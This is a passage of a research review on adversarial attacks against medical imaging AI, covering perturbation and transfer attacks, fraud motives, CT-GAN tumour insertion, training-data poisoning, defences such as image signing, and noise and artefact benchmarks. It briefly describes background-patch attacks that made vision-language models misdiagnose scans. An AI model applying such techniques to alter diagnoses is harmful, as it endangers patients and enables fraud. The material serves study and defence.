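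They offer two explanations for the fragility. The first is that medical images are full of biological texture, so large areas of the picture influence the output, including areas unrelated to the disease. The second, which they give more weight, is the size of the networks, which were designed to recognize a thousand kinds of everyday object and may be far more complex than a yes-or-no diagnosis needs. In plots of the loss around individual images, the loss rose much more steeply for medical images than for everyday ones. This shows that small changes have large effects, but it doesn't isolate network size as the cause.

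The same attacks were easy to detect. Ma and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations from the network's second-to-last layer to separate clean images from attacked ones. Its AUC was above 0.98 for every attack and task, while comparable detectors often score below 0.80 on everyday photographs. Attacks on medical images tended to move the network's focus from the lesion to tissue unrelated to the diagnosis, which left an obvious trace in the activations, whereas an attack on a photograph of a cat might move the focus from the ear to the face. However, these attacks targeted only the diagnosis, and an attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool it as well.

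The detector almost never confused clean retinal photographs with attacked ones, even though the photographs came from a variety of imaging conditions. The attacks therefore changed the network's activations in a way that the ordinary variation in that collection did not.

### Attacks through a substitute model

Outsiders can rarely inspect a hospital's model, so in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) studied attacks in which the attacker can't even query the target and has to compute the perturbation on a substitute model. They used retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes, with two network architectures.

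They chose ε by eye, trying values from 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1 and settling on 0.02 (2.6/255) as the largest change that remained subtle in all three kinds of image. At that value, the change was faintly visible on the chest X-rays.

The next table gives the target's AUC, averaged over both architectures and over one-step and multi-step attacks. "Pretrained" networks were first trained on ImageNet, and the others started from random weights.

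| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different architectures | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Random-start target, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both random-start, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both random-start, different architectures | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
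| As above, substitute trained on other, fewer images | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

At the same ε, an attack on the retinal model can thus completely reverse its ranking of patients or barely affect it. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks keep some of what they learned from ImageNet, which brings their decision boundaries closer together and helps attacks transfer. The results across tasks fit this explanation. Pretraining improved the retinal model most and also made it much easier to attack through a pretrained substitute. It did not improve the lymph-node model's performance on clean images, and attacks between pretrained lymph-node models transferred less well.

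Keeping the training data private gave limited protection. Target models were trained on only a tenth as many retinal images, none of which the attacker had. A pretrained target's score still fell from 0.88 to 0.13 under attack from a substitute with the same architecture and pretraining. A randomly initialized target's score barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.60, but that model classified poorly even before the attack.

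Finlayson and colleagues' black-box figures come from a case that favoured the attacker, because the target and substitute models shared both an architecture and ImageNet pretraining. Bortsova and colleagues also question whether medical models are especially easy to attack. In their setting, perturbations became visible before they reached full strength.

### Verdicts that change with the test

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, reviewed 16 studies of attacks on chest X-ray models from 2018 to 2021. All of them used a single dataset, and nine tested only one architecture. The team then attacked seven networks covering 18 findings, using images from the large NIH, CheXpert and PadChest datasets.

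Under a 25-step attack with ε = 1/255, the network trained on NIH images ranked a correct finding first for 13.8% of NIH images, 34.4% of CheXpert images and 3.3% of PadChest images. On the NIH images, it did better than five other networks with the same architecture. But the PadChest-trained network's top three findings agreed best with the true labels, at 35%, compared with 21% for the NIH-trained network. The order also changed with the architecture. A DenseNet did better than a ResNet on NIH images but worse on PadChest images.

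The team also devised an attack that pushes the model towards combinations of diseases that rarely occur together, because they considered such errors the most dangerous. Under this attack, the network trained on the RSNA collection had the smallest squared error, which would make it the most robust by that measure, but none of its top findings were correct. Squared error measures how far the outputs moved, and even a small movement can put them in the wrong order.

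Some of these numbers look unreliable. Top-finding accuracy rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as the attack's budget (ε) grew, even though a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. Ghamizi and colleagues think 25 steps were too few to search the larger space. The CheXpert-trained network also scored 1.6% under an attack computed on itself and 1.3% to 1.4% under attacks computed on other networks. Attacks are normally weaker on networks they weren't computed on, so part of that low score may come from poor agreement on clean images. The paper's case for using several datasets and metrics is stronger than any of its rankings.

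Wasserman (2022) reports an even wider spread in *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50 for skin lesions fell to 0% accuracy at ε = 0.01, while a ResNet-50 for pneumothorax kept 80.5% at ε = 0.32, nearly a third of the brightness range if the scale runs from 0 to 1. Yet Ma and colleagues had reduced the same architecture to 0% at ε = 1/255 on X-rays from the same collection. Wasserman's two versions of the pneumothorax network also ended at exactly the same accuracy. They may have been giving almost every image the more common answer, in which case they would look robust but be useless in a clinic.

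### CT phantoms and newer attacks

In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (June 2026), Balli, Stendardo and colleagues attacked a model that evaluates scans rather than diagnosing patients. Hospitals use model observers in place of human readers to work out how far they can lower the radiation dose before faint objects disappear. This one gives a confidence score from 0 to 3 for whether an object is present and marks the object's position. The images showed a plastic phantom with cylinders 3 to 7 mm wide, scanned on one machine at eight dose settings.

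The one-step attack changed up to 75% of the confidence ratings while the images still looked normal. Positions were harder to change, and about 42% were wrong at moderate values of ε. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful change instead of capping the change to each pixel, succeeded on 52% of ratings and 55% of positions. A change of one point on the four-point scale counted as success, so these rates are not comparable with rates of missed diagnoses.

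Balli and colleagues then applied adversarial training, which cut the Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate on ratings to 7%, or to 13% when the training also covered positions. After training, the one-step attack almost never worked below ε = 0.01, but it still changed about 60% of ratings near ε = 0.1.

The eight dose settings also allow a comparison with real noise. If photon noise dominates, the lowest dose, 4.4 mGy, produces about 50% more noise than the highest, 10.2 mGy. The original model handled this variation about as well as human readers, despite its weakness under attack. Adversarial training did not significantly change its performance across the doses. However, both versions had trained on images from all eight settings, so neither was tested at a new dose. The scans also came from a single machine, so the results can't show whether the defence would help on another scanner.

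Other attacks published in 2026 target vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on four freely available image encoders and transferred them to six larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. They used 1,000 images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans and skin images, and changed only background patches away from the suspected disease. In one example, a model that had reported a possible brain tumour described the altered scan as normal.

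The attack caused wrong but plausible diagnoses across the models, although it worked better on open general-purpose models than on Gemini. It reached its full effect only at ε = 16/255 and was weaker at 4/255 and 8/255. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, so the scores cannot be compared with the accuracies of ordinary classifiers. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) includes a smaller case study in which GPT-4.1 misread altered chest X-rays from a set of 100.

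In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) object to pixel limits altogether, because a numerically small change may not look like anything an X-ray machine would produce. They had an image generator redraw each X-ray and adjusted the generator's text input until the classifier failed. AUC fell to 0.39–0.56 for a single disease and 0.44–0.49 for many diseases at once.

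Clinicians gave the same reading as before for 95.9% of the single-disease images but only 73.8% of the multi-disease ones. In the remaining quarter or so of the multi-disease images, the redrawing may have changed the visible disease, so a different answer from the classifier is not clearly an error. The images also came from a search for failures, and their realistic appearance doesn't mean they would be common in a clinic.

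### From equal size to clinical danger

In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (May 2026), Gabriel and Yusuf made the most direct claim that attack results describe ordinary clinical conditions. They audited a chest X-ray model of a type they considered for primary health centres in Nigeria. They trained a DenseNet-121 on 600 images to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs, and tested it on 150 more. Accuracy fell from 89.3% on clean images to 62.0% under a one-step white-box attack at ε = 0.021.

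They then argued that clinical systems may already be operating in the "adversarial danger zone", because scanner calibration differences, JPEG compression and network transmission all change pixels by amounts comparable to those in an attack. If this is right, an attack test would measure everyday risk, and hospitals using such models would have an urgent problem.

The threshold of 0.021 is imprecise. Gabriel and Yusuf tried 15 evenly spaced values between 0 and 0.3, and 0.021 was the smallest above zero, so the collapse could have begun well below it. The size of the perturbation on the original images is also unclear. They describe it as 2.1% of the intensity range, or about 5.4/255, but they had already rescaled the images with ImageNet's means and standard deviations. If they added the perturbation after rescaling, it amounts to only about 1.2/255 on the original images.

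They did not measure the changes caused by a scanner or by JPEG compression. They cite a survey and a paper on detecting network intrusions for the comparison of sizes. Some clinical changes are certainly this small, such as a 5 HU calibration offset in a soft-tissue CT window. But preprocessing can alter the size of a change before the image reaches the model. The histogram equalisation in the MIMIC-CXR-JPG pipeline depends only on the order of pixels from dark to bright, so it would cancel a uniform brightness offset, except for the effects of clipping and rounding. Network transmission ordinarily delivers an exact copy unless software recompresses the file.

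Even if a calibration fault changes every pixel by no more than 0.021, the model's failure under attack does not show how much harm the fault would do. The attacker could make the same change, but the fault's effect could be anywhere from harmless to the worst case within that limit. Accuracy in the worst case may be below 62%, because the one-step attack is weak.

Bortsova and colleagues had already run a good test of whether size alone does the damage. They took each adversarial perturbation and randomly shuffled its values among the pixels. The shuffled version has the same largest change, the same average change and the same overall length, and only the arrangement differs. These are the AUCs for the one-step attack:

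| | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Attack at 2.6/255 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Same values, shuffled | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Attack at 7.7/255 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Same values, shuffled | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

At 2.6/255, nearly all of the damage came from the perturbation's arrangement, as the arithmetic of L1 and L2 norms predicts for a pattern aligned with the model's weights. Size still matters somewhat, since shuffled noise at 7.7/255 lowered the retinal model's AUC by 13 points.

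However, shuffling produces noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, whereas calibration faults and JPEG artefacts have structure. The experiment shows that a change of this size need not cause a collapse, but it doesn't rule out that the changes Gabriel and Yusuf named could cause one.

Balli and colleagues measured 93 image features before and after attacks too weak to see, which gives some indication of how those changes compare with an attack. Overall brightness statistics barely changed, but some measures of local texture shifted, one of them by about 35% in successful one-step attacks on the ratings. A uniform calibration offset instead changes the average brightness and preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels.

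JPEG compression has more in common with an attack because it alters fine texture. Ford and colleagues' results on compressed photographs are a reason to take it seriously, although those photographs were far noisier than most X-rays.

The audit's results do give some hint that the model is also vulnerable to ordinary blur. Gabriel and Yusuf tried slightly blurring the attacked images as a defence, but accuracy fell further, to 34.7%, about what guessing would achieve with three classes. They concluded that blurring destroys the texture that the model relies on. If so, a patient who moves during the exposure might cause the same failure without an attack. Blurring the clean images would have tested this.

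Calibration and compression are just as easy to test directly, by adding a measured offset to the same 150 X-rays or saving them again at the hospital's JPEG setting.

### Worst cases and failure rates

For almost every test image, Finlayson, Ma and their colleagues found a tiny change that produced a wrong answer. Their models are now old, but their results are hard to dispute as proof that harmful changes exist.

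An attack success rate of 100% means that the attacker could compute a new harmful pattern for each image. It doesn't measure how often the model would fail in clinical use. A miscalibrated scanner applies much the same pattern to every patient, so it would bring accuracy to zero only if that one pattern were harmful for all of them. Some patterns, such as the adversarial patches, do work on many images, but researchers found them by optimisation.

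Estimating how often a model will fail in the clinic requires a sample of the image changes that occur there. Even a small sample is informative. If a model classifies 150 images correctly and gives the same answers after a particular calibration offset, its failure rate for that offset on similar images is very likely below 2%.

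## Who would attack a diagnostic model, and how

If people regularly altered medical images to fool diagnostic models, accuracy under attack would measure part of the models' everyday performance. Whether anyone would do this depends on what they could gain and whether they have an easier way to gain it.

### Money, waiting lists and workarounds

The best-known argument that attacks are likely is *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, which Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues published in *Science* in 2019. American insurers process billions of medical claims a year, and they increasingly use machine learning to catch false ones. Doctors and hospitals have long shaped their claims to get past insurers' checks. At one extreme is plain fraud, which the article describes as a $250 billion industry. Many providers also "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than the one they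 provided. Closer to honest practice, the Endocrine Society advised doctors not to enter the code for metabolic syndrome for patients with obesity, because insurers would probably reject the claim. It told them to enter accurate codes for the diseases that make up the syndrome instead.

Finlayson and colleagues expect the same to happen with images. Suppose an insurer pays for mole removal only if a melanoma classifier labels the mole malignant. A fraudster could send a photograph of another patient's mole. If the insurer began checking that pictures matched patients, the fraudster could perturb the right patient's photograph too slightly for a human auditor to notice. Borderline moles would suit this fraud best because experts disagree about them, so a reviewer would struggle to prove the classifier wrong. A dermatologist might get the same result by holding the camera at a particular angle,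 which is much harder to call fraud.

The article does not treat these attacks as a sign that models are generally unreliable, since such perturbations almost never arise by accident.

*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, lists the possible attackers and the access each would have. Patients increasingly supply their own pictures through telemedicine, and some might want a false positive to move up a surgical waiting list or a false negative to avoid stigma. Doctors and nurses can usually query a model but not inspect it. Insurers may have the strongest financial motive but have little access, and criminals usually break in through outdated hospital systems.

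None of these people normally has the white-box access that produced the near-total failures in attack experiments. The company that runs the model may have it, but security researchers generally assume that such a company might snoop on data but would not corrupt results. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* that an outsider could also buy the same product and extract the model from it.

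Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that some of this behaviour may not be an attack. An adversarial example makes a model's right answer wrong, while a workaround corrects a wrong one. Researchers can tell the two apart in a laboratory because they know the true label, but in a clinic often nobody does. The hypothetical examples in the *Science* article include a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid and words the record to get past an insurer's risk model. Slee compares such doctors to welfare caseworkers in Ontario, who learned to enter data so that the software's decisions matched their own view of what clients needed. He also criticises the article for concentrating on cheating by doctors and neglecting cheating by insurers.

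Someone could photograph a mole at an odd angle to commit fraud, as a workaround, or by accident. An evaluator doesn't need to know the reason, because a sound classifier should give the same answer in all three cases.

### What an attacker is free to change

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues group attackers by the inputs they are free to submit. The last column of this table applies their categories to medicine.

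| What the attacker may submit | Example outside medicine | Possible medical case |
|---|---|---|
| A given image, with changes nobody can detect (indistinguishable) | None found | Fraud against an auditor who compares the image with the original by eye |
| A given image, with any change that keeps its content (content-preserving) | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter | The right patient's mole, photographed from a favourable angle |
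| Anything that carries a required content (content-constrained) | Spam that must deliver an advertisement | A claim that must include one expensive procedure |
| Anything that looks real (non-suspicious) | An innocent-sounding recording that commands a voice assistant | A fake X-ray of a fracture in a lawsuit |
| Anything at all (unconstrained) | Unlocking a stolen phone with face recognition | An image sent to a claims system that no human checks |

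Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Subtle changes often help an attacker, but if an invisible change fails, the attacker can make a bigger one or start from a different image.

An attack on the insurer's mole classifier comes close to requiring a change invisible to the eye, but doesn't quite. The auditor normally sees only the submitted photograph, which has to look like an ordinary picture of that patient's mole. Changes of lighting, focus and angle would all pass, though many would alter thousands of pixels by more than 8/255. If the insurer held the original file, a computer could compare the two and find any change, however small. The change must be invisible only if someone compares the two images by eye.

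Attackers may also have much easier options than adversarial perturbations. A common example in the research literature is a stop sign with subtle markings that fool a self-driving car, but a vandal could knock the sign over instead. An attacker can also rely on the model's ordinary mistakes. If a melanoma classifier wrongly flags 10% of benign moles, a fraudulent clinic with photographs of 1,000 benign moles has about 100 that the model will call melanoma without any alteration. Defences that lower accuracy on clean images make this easier because the model makes more mistakes.

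Resistance to small changes also does not carry over to cruder ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 30% of the brightness range. When Gilmer's team altered only the background around each digit, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing random lines across an image also fooled it, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the network.

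Whether a defence is worth having depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose it costs c percentage points of accuracy on clean images and gains g points on attacked ones. It raises overall accuracy only if the share p of attacked images satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

A defence that lowers accuracy on unattacked images by 2 percentage points and raises it on attacked images by 60 breaks even when about one image in 31 is an attack. In a comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, the break-even share for one defended network was 7.1%. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, so it would understate a defence's value if attackers chose the most damaging errors. Goodfellow, a co-author, adds that the rarity of errors is a poor guide to security, because an attacker who finds one can repeat it.

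### Lesions, swapped files and poisoned training data

Bortsova and colleagues argued in 2020 that adding small, bounded noise to a scan was a more feasible attack than painting in a convincing tumour, and therefore a more likely one. They reasoned that the noise keeps the image realistic and doesn't alter the anatomy, while painting in a tumour needed a large training set and gave the attacker little control over the result.

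But Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, had already automated this kind of image editing. They trained one image generator to add lung tumours to CT scans and another to remove them, using a free collection of 888 scans. Each generator took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card. They also intercepted and altered scans on a working hospital's network during a covert security test. The motives they list include insurance fraud, sabotaging a rival's research, forcing a political candidate to withdraw and even murder. An extortionist could alter a few scans and demand payment for revealing which ones.

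A fake tumour added to a scan can mislead both a radiologist and a model, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the model. CT-GAN's scans fooled a prize-winning cancer screening network in nearly every case, although they were not optimised against that network. Adversarial noise affects only the model. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) suggests that an expert may easily catch a noise attack, because the model's answer contradicts what the image plainly shows. Noise is therefore a poor way to harm a patient whose scan a radiologist also reads. It makes more sense against a system whose answers nobody checks, such as automatic approval of claims.

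Replacing the whole file requires even less skill. But Zhou and colleagues point out that radiologists can consult earlier scans and clinical notes, which may not match the substitute. A fraudster who sends a single image to an insurer or a court may face no such comparison.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data before the model reaches the clinic. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) reviews 41 security studies and concludes that 100 to 500 altered samples can be enough, usually with a success rate of at least 60%. In one hypothetical case, an insider adds 250 images to a training set of a million, and the resulting model misses early lung cancers in particular groups of patients. An employee who contributes images as part of the job would need no special access. Abtahi estimates that detection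 would commonly take 6 to 12 months, partly because the errors would resemble ordinary bias or distribution shift.

These figures are uncertain, and Abtahi rates confidence in the radiology scenario as only medium because much of the evidence comes from related fields. Still, one successful poisoning could affect every hospital that uses the model, while an attacker who perturbs images needs access to each image.

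### Whether clinicians notice

Mirsky and colleagues asked three radiologists to diagnose 80 CT scans without telling them that some were fake. The radiologists found cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had tumours added, and declared healthy 94% of those whose scans had tumours removed. After a warning, they read 20 more scans and still misdiagnosed 60% of the additions and 87% of the removals. They also mistook some genuine scans for fakes. Cruder fakes, made by pasting in tumours cut from other scans, were easier to spot. One of the radiologists identified all ten of these but also suspected three of the ten genuine scans.

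In mammography, Zhou and colleagues used a generator to add or remove cancerous tissue and asked five breast specialists to judge whether images were real. The readers recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images, and the one with the lowest score had 14 years of experience. The readers then studied 100 real images beside their altered versions. Afterwards, one reader's detection rate rose from 35% to 51% with almost no loss of accuracy on real images. Another's rose from 51% to 65%, but that reader's accuracy on real images fell from 65% to 49%. The least experienced reader became less accurate overall and detected 27% of the fakes, down from 44%.

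AI can now generate a whole X-ray. In a study published in March 2026, 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half made by ChatGPT or by RoentGen, a generator for chest images. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* reports that only 41% of the readers noticed the fakes unprompted, and that average accuracy was 75% once they knew to look. SciTechDaily's *Even Doctors Can't Tell These AI X-Rays Are Fake* reports that experience again made no difference. Bortsova and colleagues' argument that synthesis is too difficult is therefore much weaker than it was in 2020, at least for attackers who don't need the image to match a particular patient's records.

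All these studies changed or invented anatomy, so they give no visibility threshold for ε. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) measured one in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, using microscope images of kidney tumours. They attacked three image tiles at 50 strengths and asked a doctor, who was not told the strengths, whether any noise was visible. The threshold was ε = 0.19 for attacks on a ResNet and 0.13 for a vision transformer, a newer type of network. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, these values are about 48/255 and 33/255.

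A threshold based on one observer and three tiles is only a rough guide. It is also far above the 2.6/255 at which Bortsova and colleagues found perturbations faintly visible on chest X-rays. Stained tissue has fine texture that can hide noise, while much of a chest X-ray is smooth, so no single ε marks the limit of what people can see in medical images.

The perturbations that degraded the pathology models' performance were far below this threshold. At ε = 0.0015, less than a hundredth of the visible level, the ResNet's AUC fell from 0.960 to 0.429. That perturbation is about 0.4 of a grey level, too small to be stored in an 8-bit file. An attacker who can only submit 8-bit files would therefore need a stronger perturbation, though it might still be invisible.

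### What researchers study and what attackers have done

Researchers have concentrated on adversarial examples that make a deployed model give wrong answers, the subject of 43.8% of the studies that Chang and colleagues surveyed. Only 8.2% examined availability attacks, which stop a system working or ruin its overall performance. Image diagnosis accounted for 41.1% of the studies, and disease risk prediction for 2%.

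Criminals have shown more interest in stealing data and shutting systems down than in attacking diagnostic models. Levy and colleagues cite reports of breaches at more than 500 healthcare organisations in 2019, affecting 23.5 million people. Chang and colleagues mention malware that prevented Illinois hospitals from submitting claims to Medicaid, the public insurance programme. They also report that US prosecutors recently charged 193 people, 76 of them medical professionals, over healthcare fraud that caused $1.6 billion in losses.

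There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone using an adversarial perturbation against a diagnostic model in clinical use. Finlayson and colleagues knew of none in 2019. Abtahi describes the eight poisoning scenarios in the 2026 paper as projections, "not documented incidents". Press coverage of the fake X-rays that year quoted warnings about fraud and hackers but gave no example of either.

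This is weak evidence that attacks never happen, because a successful one would look like an ordinary diagnostic error and few hospitals could detect it. But it means nobody can estimate from experience what share of images are attacked. A hospital that accepts lower accuracy on clean images to make its model resistant to attack therefore doesn't know how large a risk it is guarding against.

### Signing images at the scanner

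Hospitals can prevent much of this tampering without changing the model. Levy and colleagues broke five published methods for protecting medical models, showing that an attacker who knows about a defence can defeat it. They recommend securing the hospital's network and using digital signatures. The scanner computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and encrypts it with a private key. Any workstation or model can use the matching public key to check that the file has not changed since the scanner produced it. This check detects a perturbation of 1/255 as well as it detects an added tumour.

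DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, has a field for signatures, but in 2019 Mirsky and colleagues had not seen any hospital image archive use it. A supplier with more than 2,000 installations told them that its hospitals did not encrypt images in transit because this was "not common practice".

The *Science* paper had proposed something similar, a hash stored at the moment of capture. Slee objects that this would block doctors' workarounds as well as fraud, leaving doctors less room for judgement. That worry is fair for billing records but less so for images, because a dermatologist would still choose the angle and lighting before the camera computed the hash.

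For the same reason, a signature cannot stop someone from photographing the wrong mole. It also does not show whether a training image has the right label. Legitimate processing invalidates the signature unless the software signs the new version.

If every scan carries a verified signature, an attacker can no longer secretly perturb the image between the scanner and the model. A test at 4/255 would then have little value as a security check and would be useful mainly for whatever it revealed about ordinary faults. Signatures don't protect against those, because a miscalibrated scanner signs its faulty images too.

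## Controlled degradation: repeated scans and simulated artefacts

The most direct way to measure how often ordinary noise changes a model's answer is to scan the same body many times and count the changes. Researchers can't do this with patients because every CT scan adds radiation. In *Experimental and Numerical Investigations on Robustness*, Peng, Shen and colleagues (2023) instead used a phantom, a life-size artificial body with a synthetic skeleton, lungs, liver and kidneys. They chose one slice in each of four body regions and scanned each slice 150 times with the same settings, so only the noise differed between images of the same slice.

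### Noise alone can change the answer

The model was a small network that sorts CT slices into head and neck, chest, abdomen and pelvis, or legs and feet. Hospital software might use such a network to choose which organ-outlining program to run next. The team had trained it on scans of 37 patients and ten scans of the phantom at various doses. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, averaged 99.7% on unseen images.

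CT operators set the dose in milliampere-seconds (mAs), the tube current multiplied by the exposure time. Peng and colleagues' clinic commonly uses 200 mAs for high-quality scans. The scanner's minimum is 25 mAs, which is typical of low-dose screening. The table gives the share of noisy images on which the network changed its answer.

| Slice | Real scans, 200 mAs | Real scans, 25 mAs | Simulated scans, 12.5 mAs |
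|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck | 1.3% | 18% | 88.6% |
| Chest | 1.3% | 57.3% | 72.5% |
| Abdomen and pelvis | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Legs and feet | 0% | 28.7% | 41.2% |

At 25 mAs, the network labelled 86 of the 150 chest scans as abdomen. This is how often it failed under a real clinical condition. The paper calls each changed answer a "successful attack", although nobody chose the noise to do harm.

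### How to simulate CT noise

Repeated scanning is slow, so the team also tested whether simulated noise gives the same results. The standard deviation of CT noise does not describe it fully, because errors in neighbouring pixels are correlated. The noise power spectrum describes the resulting texture. It shows how much of the variance lies at each spatial frequency, from broad blotches at low frequencies to fine grain at high ones, and is flat for white noise.

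Peng and colleagues measured the spectrum by scanning each slice 20 times at 25 mAs, averaging the images and subtracting the average from each one. This left 20 images of noise alone, from which they computed

$$S(f_x, f_y) = \frac{\Delta_x \Delta_y}{N_x N_y} \Big\langle \big|\mathcal{F}\{n(x,y)\}\big|^2 \Big\rangle$$

Here n is a noise image, F is the Fourier transform, the angle brackets denote the average over the repeated scans, and Δ and N are the size and number of the pixels in each direction. CT noise is stronger in some parts of a slice than in others, so they divided the slice into many overlapping patches 6.8 mm wide and computed a spectrum for each. To create new noise, they filtered white noise so that each patch had its measured spectrum, blended the patches and added the result to the average image.

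A spectrum measured at one dose can serve for others. The number of photons is proportional to the mAs, and the relative error in a count of N photons is 1/√N. Taking the logarithm of the count, as CT reconstruction does, turns this into an error of about 1/√N in the measured attenuation. Filtered back projection is linear, so the noise in the image shrinks in the same proportion:

$$\frac{\sigma(\text{mAs})}{\sigma(\text{mAs}_0)} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{mAs}_0}{\text{mAs}}}$$

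Going from 200 to 25 mAs therefore multiplies the noise by √8, or about 2.8. The rule is less accurate at very low doses, where the detector's electronic noise also matters, and for newer reconstruction methods that smooth noisy regions more heavily.

For the chest slice at 25 mAs, simulated noise changed the answer in 59.6% of 1,000 images, compared with 57.3% of the real scans. The team found no statistically significant difference between simulated and real scans for any type of error at either dose. With these sample sizes, the test could have missed a gap of up to about 8 percentage points in the chest result, but that is still good agreement for most practical purposes. Simulation also made it easy to try other doses. As the dose fell, errors began at 325 mAs for the chest, 225 for the head and 100 for the legs.

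The error rates rise faster than a flat decision boundary would predict. With a flat boundary, an error rate of 1.3% at 200 mAs should grow to about 22% at 25 mAs and 29% at 12.5 mAs. It could never pass 50%, because noise that averages zero pushes the score the right way as often as the wrong way. The head slice's error rate is close to the prediction at 25 mAs (18%) but far above it at 12.5 mAs (88.6%), so heavy noise must have pushed the network's output in a consistent direction. One possible cause is max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so noise that averages zero still raises the values passed on. A test at a normal dose would have badly underestimated this network's errors at a very low one.

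### The same recipe, a different network

The network in the table happened to do worse than most. Peng and colleagues trained 100 more with the same data and settings, so only the random elements of training varied. All had average F1 scores of about 99% or higher in every region on clean test images. On the real 25 mAs scans, 86 of them changed no predictions and 14 changed at least one. Averaged over all 100, the error rates were 5.2% for the head, 1.2% for the chest, 0% for the abdomen and 3.4% for the legs. Among the 14 affected networks alone, that works out at about 37%, 9%, 0% and 24%.

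The team had picked the original network because it had the best F1 score of ten candidates, but its high accuracy on clean images did not reveal its sensitivity to noise. The result also means that a noise test applies only to the network tested, so the hospital has to repeat the test if a vendor retrains a product, even on identical data.

The team repaired the fragile network by generating simulated noise, collecting the examples that changed the network's answer and adding them to its training data. After one round, the error rate on real chest scans at 25 mAs fell from 57.3% to 15.3%, and after two rounds it was zero in all four regions. The procedure resembles adversarial training because both find failures and train the network on them, but it draws its examples from realistic noise instead of computing worst-case perturbations.

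The group had developed this repair in earlier work on a harder problem, classifying lung nodules on CT. That classifier also changed its answers under simulated noise. But the researchers had simulated the noise one small patch at a time, ignoring how it varies across a slice, and had no repeated scans to check it against. The phantom study includes that check, but only for recognising body regions, which a network can do from the size and outline of the cross-section. Nodule classification depends on small details that noise may obscure more easily. All the repeated scans also came from a single phantom, at four positions.

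### How benchmarks create and grade corruptions

Most image faults are harder to reproduce than noise, so researchers write programs that imitate them and apply these to clean images. ImageNet-C established this approach in 2019 with 15 corruptions of everyday photographs, each at five severities. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) adapted it to 12 collections of small, standardised medical images from nine kinds of imaging. Each collection has its own list of corruptions, again at five severities. The lists include general corruptions, such as noise, blur, JPEG compression and contrast changes, as well as faults specific to one kind of image, such as bubbles and stain deposits on microscope slides.

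More recent benchmarks use larger images and physical models of the equipment. An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, which fill a grid called k-space, and a Fourier transform converts them into a picture. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) therefore creates several of its artefacts in k-space. Weakening every third line produces ghost copies of the head. Two isolated spikes of high amplitude cover the image with stripes, and cutting off the outer frequencies causes ripples beside sharp edges (Gibbs ringing). The benchmark adds noise, blur, contrast changes and a bias field directly to the image.

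They chose the severities by eye, from subtle to pronounced, and say that the levels are not calibrated grades of clinical image quality. Some go far beyond what a scanner would produce. Their bias field multiplies each voxel's brightness by a factor that falls with distance from the centre. At the highest setting, this factor is about −0.05 in the corners of the volume, so the corners turn black after clipping. Their simulated ghosting only approximates patient motion, because it doesn't model any change of position during the scan.

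Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, tried to put severity on a common scale. Their benchmark has 40 corruptions, 28 of them specific to one of eight kinds of imaging, and they grade each one by structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images look:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}$$

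The μ terms are average brightness in a small neighbourhood, the σ² terms are variances, σ with both subscripts is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Level 1 covers scores from 0.90 to 0.98, and level 5 covers scores from 0.50 to 0.59. A program adjusts each corruption until its score falls in the required range, though some corruptions never reach level 5.

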